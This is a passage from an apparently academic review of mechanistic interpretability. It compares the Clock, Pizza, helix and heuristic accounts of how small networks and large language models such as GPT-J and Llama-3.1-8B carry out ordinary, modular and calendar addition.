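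Another safeguard is to test the alignment on new inputs. Choosing ten directions in a 4,096-dimensional space involves about 41,000 adjustable numbers, enough to fit a small set of pairs by accident. New pairs made from familiar numbers are a fairly easy test. A harder one is to fit the alignment on sums below 10 and then try it on larger sums. This guards against memorisation, but it doesn't answer Sutter and colleagues' objection, since a nonlinear map that had learned to add could also succeed on new numbers.

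A more pragmatic reply, discussed by Méloux and colleagues, is to give up on a unique explanation and require only that an explanation predict or control the network's behaviour. For a claim about transfer, the useful predictions concern inputs unlike those used to find the algorithm. For example, testing indirect object identification with both names repeated showed that the three-step account was incomplete. Two different algorithms may still make the same predictions on such inputs, but for many purposes the difference won't matter.

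Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, have turned this standard into a competition. Participants get a model that solves an olympiad-level mathematics problem and must predict from its internals whether it will still succeed when the problem is changed, for example by giving a triangle different side lengths. Guessing is 50% accurate. On an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe of its activations was 58% accurate, and a classifier based on the model's confidence was 69% accurate. The probe's 8-point margin over guessing is about the size of its reported uncertainty, 7.5 points. Neither baseline identifies an algorithm, and a method that does should be able to beat both.

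Even with these measures, a successful alignment does not prove that a network runs a given algorithm. Sun and Toneva treat such an alignment as necessary for that claim, but not sufficient.

### What the weights can settle

The linear attention layer of von Oswald and colleagues is one of the few cases where researchers have gone beyond outputs and interventions. Each token has 11 entries, ten for the input and one for the label, so two 11-by-11 tables describe the whole layer. One is the product of the query and key matrices, and the other is the product of the value and output matrices. In the construction, the first table compares only inputs and the second moves only labels.

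Individual matrices don't have to match the construction, because different matrices can have the same product. The layer has no softmax, so doubling one table and halving the other also leaves its output unchanged. After correcting for this scaling, von Oswald and colleagues found that the trained tables approximately matched the constructed ones. They also averaged the trained and constructed weights, and the resulting layer had the same loss as both. An average of two unrelated solutions would usually perform much worse. For the five-layer network, the same correction was not enough and averaging the weights increased the loss, so the evidence for that network's algorithm is mainly a match in behaviour.

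Shen and colleagues compared the construction with LLaMA-7B's weights and found that LLaMA's key and query matrices are far less sparse. At that model's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed matrices would be zero. This mismatch is weaker evidence than it seems, because a rotation of the residual stream that leaves the model's outputs unchanged would fill in most of the zeros. A fair comparison would first have to find the directions in which LLaMA holds inputs and labels, if it has such directions, and then compare the matrix products.

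A weight-level match has the advantage of covering every input. For three numbers from 0 to 99 there are a million inputs and a trillion ordered pairs of base and source, so an interchange experiment can only sample them. Suppose one ReLU neuron in the adding network computes ReLU(a − 96) and corrupts the answer. It outputs zero whenever a is 96 or less, so experiments on smaller numbers would never reveal it. Reading the weights would reveal the neuron and, from its bias of −96, when it becomes active. It can also establish that a connection is absent, which an intervention can't do if the connection simply had no effect for the inputs tested.

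### Why large models resist this

Anyone with a model's weights can multiply its attention matrices, however large the model is, but the result is hard to interpret. The tables for induction heads were readable because those heads worked on tokens in an attention-only model. In a deep model, a head's input is a residual stream to which many MLP layers have already contributed, so a table of tokens describes only part of it.

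Wang and colleagues partly got around this in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. To check that name-mover heads copy names, they took the residual vector for each name after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, then by the unembedding matrix. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time. The check needs activations as well as weights, and it covers only the names they tried.

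MLP layers can't be reduced to one table in the same way. A ReLU layer is linear as long as the same neurons stay active, but each pattern of active neurons has its own table. A layer with two neurons has up to four patterns, and a layer with 3,072 neurons, the number in each MLP layer of GPT-2 small, has up to 2^3,072. The weights alone don't show which patterns occur on real text.

Superposition causes a similar problem for individual connections. In the pentagon that stores five features in two dimensions, a neuron that reads feature A also picks up 0.31 of each neighbouring feature. A table of connections between features would include these unwanted entries as well as the useful one. Their effect depends on how often the features are active together and whether a later bias removes the interference. Analysing a large model's weights therefore also requires information about its activations,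 so the analysis loses some of the advantage of covering every input.

Parameter decomposition tries to find better units than heads and neurons. It splits the weights into a sum of simpler pieces:

W = W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ

The method of Braun and colleagues (2025) searches for pieces that together reproduce the network's original weights. Each piece should be as simple as possible, and only a few should be needed for any one input, so that removing the rest leaves the output almost unchanged. On the five-feature network, the method recovers five pieces, one for each feature. A piece can extend over several layers, so the method could in principle isolate a mechanism that no single head contains.

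The first demonstrations all used toy models. Later in 2025, Christensen and Riggs extended the approach to transformers and recovered the two steps of the induction circuit from a toy model. They also applied it to GPT-2 small and found pieces related to concepts such as golf and basketball. These pieces are far from a full account of the model's weights. The method also relies on data to decide which pieces an input needs, so it could miss a piece that matters only on rare inputs.

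A different strategy is to train a model whose weights are easier to read. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most weights to be exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained such models on Python code in 2025. One circuit they traced decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark:

1. In an early MLP layer, one neuron becomes active at any quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
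2. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key, so it attends to the opening mark. It uses the second neuron as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the end of the string.
3. The model predicts a closing mark of the same type.

Because there are so few connections, the researchers could follow this path weight by weight, including through the MLP layer. But sparsity also makes models less capable, and Gao and colleagues reported difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is roughly 100,000 times larger. A sparse model is also a different network from the dense models that people use. Gao and colleagues have preliminary results on connecting sparse models to existing dense ones, but until such a connection is reliable, an algorithm found in a sparse model remains a small-network finding that may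 not transfer.

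## Modular addition in small networks

Before asking whether a large model uses a small network's algorithm, it helps to know whether small networks use the same algorithm as each other. Modular addition, the task from the grokking experiments, is the best one for checking this because researchers have studied how networks do it using weights, activations and ablations together. The sum of a and b modulo p is the remainder, from 0 to p − 1, when a + b is divided by p. For example, 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7.

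The network receives a and b as separate tokens and has to pick the answer from p candidates. The tokens carry no information about size or order, so the network must learn from examples how the numbers are related.

### The Clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out a procedure that researchers now call the Clock:

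1. The embedding turns a into the angle A = 2πka/p and stores its cosine and sine. It does the same for b, giving the angle B. The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times the numbers go round the circle before they repeat.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two angles with the standard identities:

   cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

   sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

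3. Each candidate answer c has its own angle, C = 2πkc/p. The output weights score it by

   cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

   which is the same as cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). For the correct answer, the angle is a whole number of turns and the score is 1, the maximum.
4. The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7 with k = 1. The angle of 3 is 3 × 360°/7, or about 154°, and the angle of 5 is about 257°. Their cosines are −0.90 and −0.22, and their sines are 0.43 and −0.97. The first identity gives cos(A + B) = 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62 and the second gives sin(A + B) = −0.10 + 0.88 = 0.78. Those are the cosine and sine of 51°, which is the angle of 1. The candidates score as follows:

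| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the correct answer ranks first by only 0.38. Adding a second frequency increases the lead to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other. The single-frequency lead shrinks as p grows. Nanda and colleagues used p = 113, where an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14, almost as much as the correct one, but −0.990 at k = 35.

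### Evidence for the Clock

The main network was a one-layer transformer with 4 attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It relied on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The weights provide the clearest evidence. If the account is right, the matrix that maps MLP neurons to logits should contain only ten directions, a cosine and a sine wave for each of those five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that these ten directions reproduce the matrix with an error of under 0.55%. They then projected the MLP's activations onto the same directions and got cos(A + B) and sin(A + B), with 93% to 98% of the variance explained. Ablations also supported the account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits increased the loss considerably, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%, so the other components were noise that slightly hurt performance.

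Nanda and colleagues couldn't fully isolate the second step, which computes products such as cos A cos B, where both factors depend on the input. An attention head can compute such products because its attention weights depend on a and b and multiply vectors that also depend on them. They traced products to two heads, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two heads only amplified the embeddings, which leaves the MLP to form the products for the remaining three frequencies. A ReLU layer has no direct way to multiply, and although Nanda and colleagues showed that the right products come out of the MLP, they didn't show how its neurons produce them.

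### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, fixed the attention so that it always gives a and b equal weight, which takes away its ability to multiply. The networks still learned to add modulo 59. They placed the numbers on circles as before, but then averaged the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is

cos((A − B)/2) · (cos((A + B)/2), sin((A + B)/2))

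Its direction gives half the angle of the sum, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart a and b are. If the first factor is negative, the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre, half a turn away. Doubling the angle removes this ambiguity, because half a turn becomes a full one. The MLP can do the doubling with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting score is

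|cos((A − B)/2)| · cos(A + B − C)

This is the Clock's score with an extra factor in front. Four pairs whose sum is 1 modulo 7 show its effect on the score of the correct answer at k = 1:

| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 and 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Pizza fails completely when the two numbers are exactly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums are different. Other frequencies help because numbers nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. Zhong and colleagues found that a fixed-attention network was 32.8% accurate when restricted to one circle and 91.4% accurate with three. A network with ordinary attention was 100% accurate with three.

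Networks trained with a mixture of fixed and ordinary attention switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention increased. Wider networks switched at a higher share. Width alone can therefore change which algorithm a network learns, so an algorithm found in a small network may not transfer to a larger one.

Many of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those for later work.

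### How the MLP doubles an angle

Zhong and colleagues had checked that the MLP doubles the angle by running it on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how it does so. In their fixed-attention networks, each neuron works mainly at one frequency and has a phase φ, an offset that determines which angles activate it. Its output weights have a phase too, and this is almost exactly 2φ. Leaving out the factor that depends on a − b, the neurons at one frequency together compute

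Σᵢ wᵢ · ReLU(cos((A + B)/2 + φᵢ)) · cos(C + 2φᵢ) ≈ ⅔ cos(A + B − C)

The left side estimates the area under a curve in the standard way, by adding up thin rectangles. Each neuron contributes one rectangle of width wᵢ. The right side is the exact area, which is the score the network needs. More neurons give a better estimate. For example, if all the angles are zero, the exact area is 0.67, and eight evenly spaced neurons of equal width would give 0.79, while twelve would give 0.72.

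In the main network, which had 512 neurons, the error was 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues also trained 150 other networks. In 100 of the 151, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency, and the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies in those networks. The explanation therefore covers most of the networks.

They also found that the main network's logits fit the Clock's formula better than Pizza's (R² of 0.98 against 0.86), even though its attention was fixed. The neurons had a weaker second frequency, at twice the main one, which raises the correct answer's score when a and b are nearly opposite, the case Pizza handles poorly. This makes the output look like a Clock's, so classifying the network by its logits alone would identify the wrong algorithm.

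### Whether the Clock is a separate algorithm

The networks with ordinary attention may be closer to Pizza than Zhong and colleagues thought. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) grouped the neurons of trained networks by frequency and examined the inputs to each group just before the ReLU. These inputs should form a circle if the attention had already added the angles, or fill a disc if it had averaged the points. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a disc with both kinds of attention, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. The examples included one Clock network and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

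Their argument includes a theorem that excludes the Clock, but the theorem assumes that each neuron's input is one wave in a plus one wave in b, with no products. The conclusion therefore depends on the measurements. These are good evidence about what enters the MLP, but they don't explain some differences, such as the two products that Nanda and colleagues found in attention heads and the behaviour of Zhong and colleagues' networks when restricted to a single circle.

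A fourth architecture, an MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side, kept the two angles separate instead. Its inputs therefore formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one point for every pair of angles. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that the disc is a flattened torus, and argue that all four architectures therefore use the same class of shapes.

### A family that recurs with different members

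Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining them that can always be undone. Another is the set of rearrangements of five objects, where combining means doing one rearrangement after another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group. It uses representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements:

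ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

The network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹, which is largest when c = ab. In modular addition, ρ(a) is a rotation by 2πka/p and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The Clock is therefore a special case of this algorithm, and each frequency k corresponds to one representation.

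Chughtai and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four random seeds each. All the networks contained the matrices this algorithm needs, but differed in which representations they used and how many. In 50 runs on rearrangements of five objects, most networks used two representations and some used more. Networks trained on modular addition vary in the same way. Among those Nanda and colleagues trained with other seeds, one used frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that networks share principles, and contrast it with strong universality, which would require the same features and circuits every time.

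The learning rule seems to make little difference to how much trained networks agree with each other. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that networks trained with different rules agree about as much as networks trained with the same rule from different seeds, although one rule spread the computation over more frequencies.

Even weak universality is disputed at the multiplication step. Chughtai and colleagues found the product ρ(ab) in the neurons and showed that removing it destroys performance, but they explained how ReLUs do the multiplication only when the matrices have a single entry. Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets, which are sets of elements that are equivalent in some respect. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for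 Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat that result as refuting the claim that the representation algorithm is universal.

### One abstract algorithm

McCracken and colleagues propose a replacement based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which makes it possible to solve a problem modulo 15 by solving it modulo 3 and modulo 5. For 8 + 11 = 19, the remainder modulo 3 is 1, so the answer is 1, 4, 7, 10 or 13. The remainder modulo 5 is 4, so the answer is 4, 9 or 14. Each of these lists is a coset, and only 4 is on both.

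A prime such as 7 has no factors except 1 and itself, so the exact method doesn't apply. But a neuron can still respond to an approximate coset, a set of numbers that are close together on the circle for its frequency. In the earlier table, the candidates with positive scores are 0, 1 and 2 at k = 1, and 1, 4 and 5 at k = 2, so only 1 is in both sets. On this account, Clock, Pizza and plain MLPs all narrow down the answer by combining approximate cosets.

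The evidence covers MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, over many training settings. McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons' inputs with fitted waves and found that this usually preserved accuracy. They also proved that random frequencies are enough to separate the correct answer from the others if the number of frequencies is proportional to the logarithm of the modulus p. The number that networks learned grew roughly in proportion to this logarithm. One-layer MLPs without trainable embeddings were an exception because they used every available frequency, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

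Their algorithm is deliberately a template. They compare it to breadth-first search, which is the same method whether a program stores its data in a linked list or a queue. The template excludes a network that memorises every sum, and one that adds the two numbers as lengths along a line and subtracts p if the total is too large. But it fits both Clock, which multiplies, and Pizza, which averages, because it describes them at a level that leaves out this difference. It therefore can't settle the dispute over Clock and Pizza.

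### Majority voting

He and colleagues, in their 2026 analysis of modular addition, explain how imperfect neurons add up to a correct answer. They studied two-layer networks with 512 neurons and p = 23. Squaring is easier to analyse than ReLU, and with it one neuron's contribution to the score of c is proportional to

cos²((A − B)/2) · [cos(A + B − C) + 2cos(C + 2φ) + cos(A + B + C + 4φ)]

The first term in the brackets is the score the network needs. The other two are errors that depend on the neuron's phase. If the phases at one frequency are spread evenly around the circle, the errors cancel, leaving only the first term. He et al. call this majority voting because each neuron's output acts as a biased vote, and the biases differ between neurons.

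The factor in front resembles Pizza's and doesn't cancel. He and colleagues prove that when every frequency takes part equally, this factor leaves smaller false peaks at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, in suitable units, the correct answer, 1, would score 2.5, the false answers 6 and 3 would score 0.75, and all the others would score −1.

To test whether squaring can stand in for ReLU, He and colleagues swapped different activation functions into networks that had already been trained with ReLU. Accuracy stayed at 100% with x² or |x| and fell to about 4%, or chance, with x or x³. The networks therefore depend on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike. The assumption that every frequency takes part is more restrictive. It holds for these wide networks, which used all 11 available frequencies, but not for Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which used only 5 of 56.

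This work also explains why the frequencies vary between seeds. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, which grow at different rates during training. The frequency that comes to dominate usually started out strong, with its input and output phases already nearly aligned. Which frequencies dominate seems to have little effect on performance. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes hand-built networks for p = 97 that performed the same with random frequencies as with evenly assigned ones. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that trained neurons also spread evenly over frequencies and phases in a generalised version of the task.

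### Choosing the description that should recur

Whether small networks share an algorithm for modular addition depends on the grain of the description:

| Description | Small networks that share it |
|---|---|
| Score the answers on circles of several frequencies and add up the scores | nearly all the networks analysed in detail |
| Average the two points, then double the angle | networks with fixed attention; disputed for ordinary attention |
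| Double the angle by summing over neurons with evenly spread phases | most of Yip and colleagues' fixed-attention networks |
| Use frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | one network |

Even the first row has limits, because researchers have mostly analysed networks with circular embeddings, and many of Zhong and colleagues' networks had none.

Anyone who claims that a large model adds "with the Clock" therefore has to specify a row, since each row calls for different evidence. For the first, it would be enough to show that the model encodes numbers on circles and uses them to score answers periodically. To show that the model adds angles rather than averaging points, researchers would have to examine what enters the MLP, because a Pizza network can produce the same logits as a Clock. The particular frequencies are unlikely to transfer to a large model, since they change even when the same small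 network is retrained from a new seed.

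## Addition in large language models

The best-known claim that large models use the Clock comes from *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025). They tested GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. In all three models, each input number and each answer is a single token, so the models never have to combine separate digits.

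These are ordinary sums with no modulus, so the numbers don't wrap around. A model could encode them as lengths along a line, and a circle isn't the obvious choice.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark first looked at how GPT-J encodes single numbers after its first layer. The numbers from 0 to 99 lie roughly in order along one direction, while other patterns repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. They therefore modelled the activation for a number a as a combination of nine quantities, namely a and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair is a Fourier feature, which places the numbers on a circle so that their positions repeat every T numbers. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so they call this shape a generalised helix.

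The repeating patterns alone are shaky evidence. The one with period 2 showed up when they analysed 360 numbers and vanished with 361, and they chose period 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. The better evidence comes from patching. They gave GPT-J a sum such as 12 + 59 and replaced its activation at the first number with the one their fit gives for, say, 36. If the fit captures what the model uses, the logit of 95 should rise. These are the average rises at the best layer:

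| Inserted activation | Rise in the logit of the new answer |
|---|---|
| The real activation for the new number | 8.34 |
| Helix (line and four circles) | 7.21 |
| Four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Ninth-degree polynomial | 3.09 |

Principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, provide a baseline that assumes no particular shape. The helix outperformed this baseline and recovered 86% of the full effect. Leaving out the line reduced the effect only slightly, which suggests that the circles carry most of the information GPT-J uses to add. The helix also outperformed the baseline on numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark had excluded from the fit, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect.

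The helix does not fully describe how GPT-J encodes numbers. It did better than principal components for subtracting 23, but worse for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also suggest why a model would use circles for ordinary sums. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number representations and added numbers as lengths along it. The fit was almost perfect (R² of 0.997), but for answers below 100 this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. On a long line, 95 and 96 are so close together that a small error turns one into the other, whereas on a circle with period 2 they are on opposite sides.

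### From the helix to the Clock

Applied to ordinary sums, the Clock would add the two angles on each circle separately. For 36 + 59 this gives:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Answers that fit (0 to 198) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | numbers ending in 0 or 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 130° | 212° | 342° | 95 and 195 |

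The line can then rule out 195. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J works in this order:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token, the equals sign.
2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for a + b.
3. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn this helix into logits.

Several patching results support this outline. At some layers, a nine-quantity helix for a + b was a better substitute for the activation at the equals sign than 27 principal components. The most important neurons also change at about the expected depth, responding mainly to a and b separately up to layer 18 and mainly to a + b from layer 19 on. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of the top 1% of neurons with fitted waves and removed the variation in all the others, GPT-J kept about 75% of the accuracy it had with those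 neurons' real inputs.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix for a + b in all three models and took this as compelling evidence that all three use the Clock algorithm. But a model that encodes every number as a helix would encode its answer as one too, whichever algorithm it used. Identifying the Clock requires knowing how the model combines the two angles, and they acknowledge that they don't know this. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities but could not isolate them, and they mention the Pizza algorithm as a reason to expect other solutions.

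The evidence is also weaker for Llama-3.1-8B than for the other two models. The helix for a + b had less effect in Llama, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm. They suggest that its gated MLPs are the reason, since each neuron in them multiplies two values computed separately from the residual stream.

### Waves, heuristics and parallel pathways

A year earlier, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) had found similar features in GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, they fine-tuned the model on short word problems with numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of new problems right, and then examined what each layer adds to the logits. Some contributions were slow waves, which raise the logits of every number close to the answer. Others were fast waves with periods of about 2,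 2.5, 5 and 10, which raise those of every number with the right remainder. For 15 + 93, for example, one MLP layer raised the logits of all the even numbers.

They filtered out one kind of wave at a time and measured accuracy:

| Removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow waves | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast waves | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors also fit this division. Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model was off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without fast waves in attention, it was off by less than 6.

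To find where the circles come from, Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-2-XL from random weights on the addition problems alone. It developed no Fourier features and reached only 94.4% accuracy. The smaller GPT-2 reached 54.0% from scratch, but 100% when they gave it fixed number embeddings from a pretrained model. The circles therefore seem to come from pretraining on ordinary text, whereas the small modular-addition networks developed them by learning the task alone.

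*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes a less orderly mechanism. The study covered all four arithmetic operations in Llama-3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough for nearly all of the arithmetic behaviour. Most of these neurons followed a simple rule. One was active in subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of the numbers in that range. Others responded when a number was even or fell within some interval. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule.

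Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models add using a "bag of heuristics", many weak rules that each make the right answer slightly more likely, rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. To test this, they removed all the neurons that follow a given rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems to which the rule applies, and by less on other problems. The researchers defined the categories of rules by eye, which they acknowledge as a limitation. A neuron can match such a rule and still be part of a more systematic method.

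The fourth account comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which Anthropic researchers traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes how the model adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the answer is around 92, and another uses only the last digits to find that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. The tracing method replaces the model's neurons with units that are easier to interpret and follows their effects on one another, so it shows an approximation of the model's computation on a single prompt.

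### Whether these accounts conflict

At a coarse grain, all four describe the same procedure. The model estimates the size of the answer, works out some of its remainders, and picks the number that fits both:

| Study | Size of the answer | Remainders |
|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | line and period-100 circle | circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 |
| Zhou and colleagues | slow waves | fast waves |
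| Nikankin and colleagues | neurons for ranges | neurons for even numbers and similar patterns |
| Lindsey and colleagues | "around 92" | "ends in 5" |

Much of the apparent disagreement between waves and heuristics therefore comes from describing the same activity at different levels of detail. A neuron that is active for even numbers follows a rule, but its activity is also a wave with period 2. The activity of a neuron for answers between 150 and 180 could be one crest of a slow wave. Nikankin and colleagues treat Fourier features as a real but partial description, since many of the rules they found could rely on these features.

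Two disagreements remain about the details, one of which is how closely the neurons coordinate. In the Clock, the neurons at each period must together produce an output that points to the correct angle for every pair of numbers. A bag of heuristics doesn't need this coordination and could easily leave some pairs uncovered.

The studies also disagree about which components do the computing. Zhou and colleagues attribute the computation of remainders mainly to attention layers, while the other studies of open models find that MLPs do most of the computing. These findings could both be right, since the models differ and Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned theirs. The attention layers in GPT-2-XL may also only pass on remainders that earlier MLPs have computed. Kantamneni and Tegmark found five attention heads in GPT-J that do this, taking the helix for a + b from earlier MLPs and writing it to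 the output.

### Months and weekdays

Calendar questions are a better test of the small-network finding because months and weekdays wrap around. For example, finding that February is six months after August requires addition modulo 12. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models represent weekdays and months as circles. A model could start at August, move halfway around the circle of months and arrive at February, as the Clock algorithm would.

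However, their results also show that GPT-2 has these circles but can't answer the questions. The shape of the circle is in dispute. Activations from ordinary text can seem to fall between two weekdays, as if the model used the whole ring. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) puts each of the seven weekdays after the same text to test whether the activations move around the ring or the preceding text merely shifts them.

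Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, compared how Llama-3.1-8B answers such questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock with how it does ordinary addition. With months numbered from January = 1, the model was always right when the starting month plus the number of months to count forward came to 12 or less. When the total was more than 12, so that the answer passed December, accuracy was only 55%. A model that simply moved around a circle of months should find both kinds of question equally easy, so the errors were early evidence that Llama used another method.

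### Finding the step that combines the inputs

To locate the computation, Feucht and colleagues applied distributed alignment search (DAS) at the last token, separately for each task. They searched for three quantities: the starting point, the number to add, and the answer. For example, they took the starting month from "six months after October" and inserted it into "two months after April". If they had found the right directions, the model should answer December.

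The MLP in layer 18 turned out to be the turning point. This is how often swaps on test prompts had the predicted effect:

| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Number to add, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After this MLP, swaps of the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often. The answer could be swapped only from this point on, which rules out a risk with DAS, that the directions it learns do the addition themselves. For ordinary addition, the two inputs were harder to separate even before the MLP.

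These results show where the model combines its inputs, which is the same place for all four tasks. They don't show what it computes there, because a swap would make the model answer "February" whether the directions held February or the number 14.

Feucht and colleagues also found the twelve-month and seven-day circles at the token for the starting month or day. The model combines its inputs at the last token, but they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer there until layers 22 to 25, after that step had already happened.

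### Fourteen on the way to February

Feucht and colleagues swapped activations between tasks to test whether layer 18 produces 14 or February. They ran the model on "six months after August" and inserted the part of the activations that holds the answer into an ordinary addition prompt. The model then tended to output 14. Across all such swaps, it output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it never output a month. They suggest that the extra 100 appears because calendar sums are always small, so representing the hundreds is unnecessary.

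Totals of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but after the swap the model gave different numbers for them. If layer 18 had computed the total modulo 12, the numbers would have been the same.

The same experiment helps explain the errors by showing that the model can add correctly and then fail to convert the sum into a month. Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but a swap into an addition prompt can reveal the correct total, 30. Among questions the model answered wrongly, 63% of swaps gave the right total.

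The experimenters tested that conversion with swaps in the other direction. When they inserted the result of 6 + 8 into any question about months, the model should have answered February. On the months task, these swaps succeeded about as often as the model answers comparable questions correctly on its own. The success rate was at least 40% on all three calendar tasks.

This is the strongest evidence in the study for an algorithm, because it identifies the intermediate quantity. Feucht and colleagues fitted the directions to each task separately, and nothing in the fitting trained the directions to translate months into numbers, so the match between tasks must come from the model.

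The weekday results are less clear. When Feucht and colleagues swapped a weekday total into addition, it came out 4 too high, as if the model counted Monday as 5. The results of a later experiment made most sense with Saturday as 0. The researchers say they don't understand how the model numbers the weekdays, but they are confident that it uses the same neurons for them.

### Steering with circles from another task

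The swaps show that the model computes a sum but not how the sum is encoded, so Feucht and colleagues trained probes to read Fourier features of the sum from ordinary addition prompts. The best periods were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, all of which fit base 10. When they applied the same probes to questions about months, weekdays and hours, the totals also formed circles with those periods. None of them is the natural period of a calendar task, which would be 12 for months, 7 for weekdays and 24 for hours.

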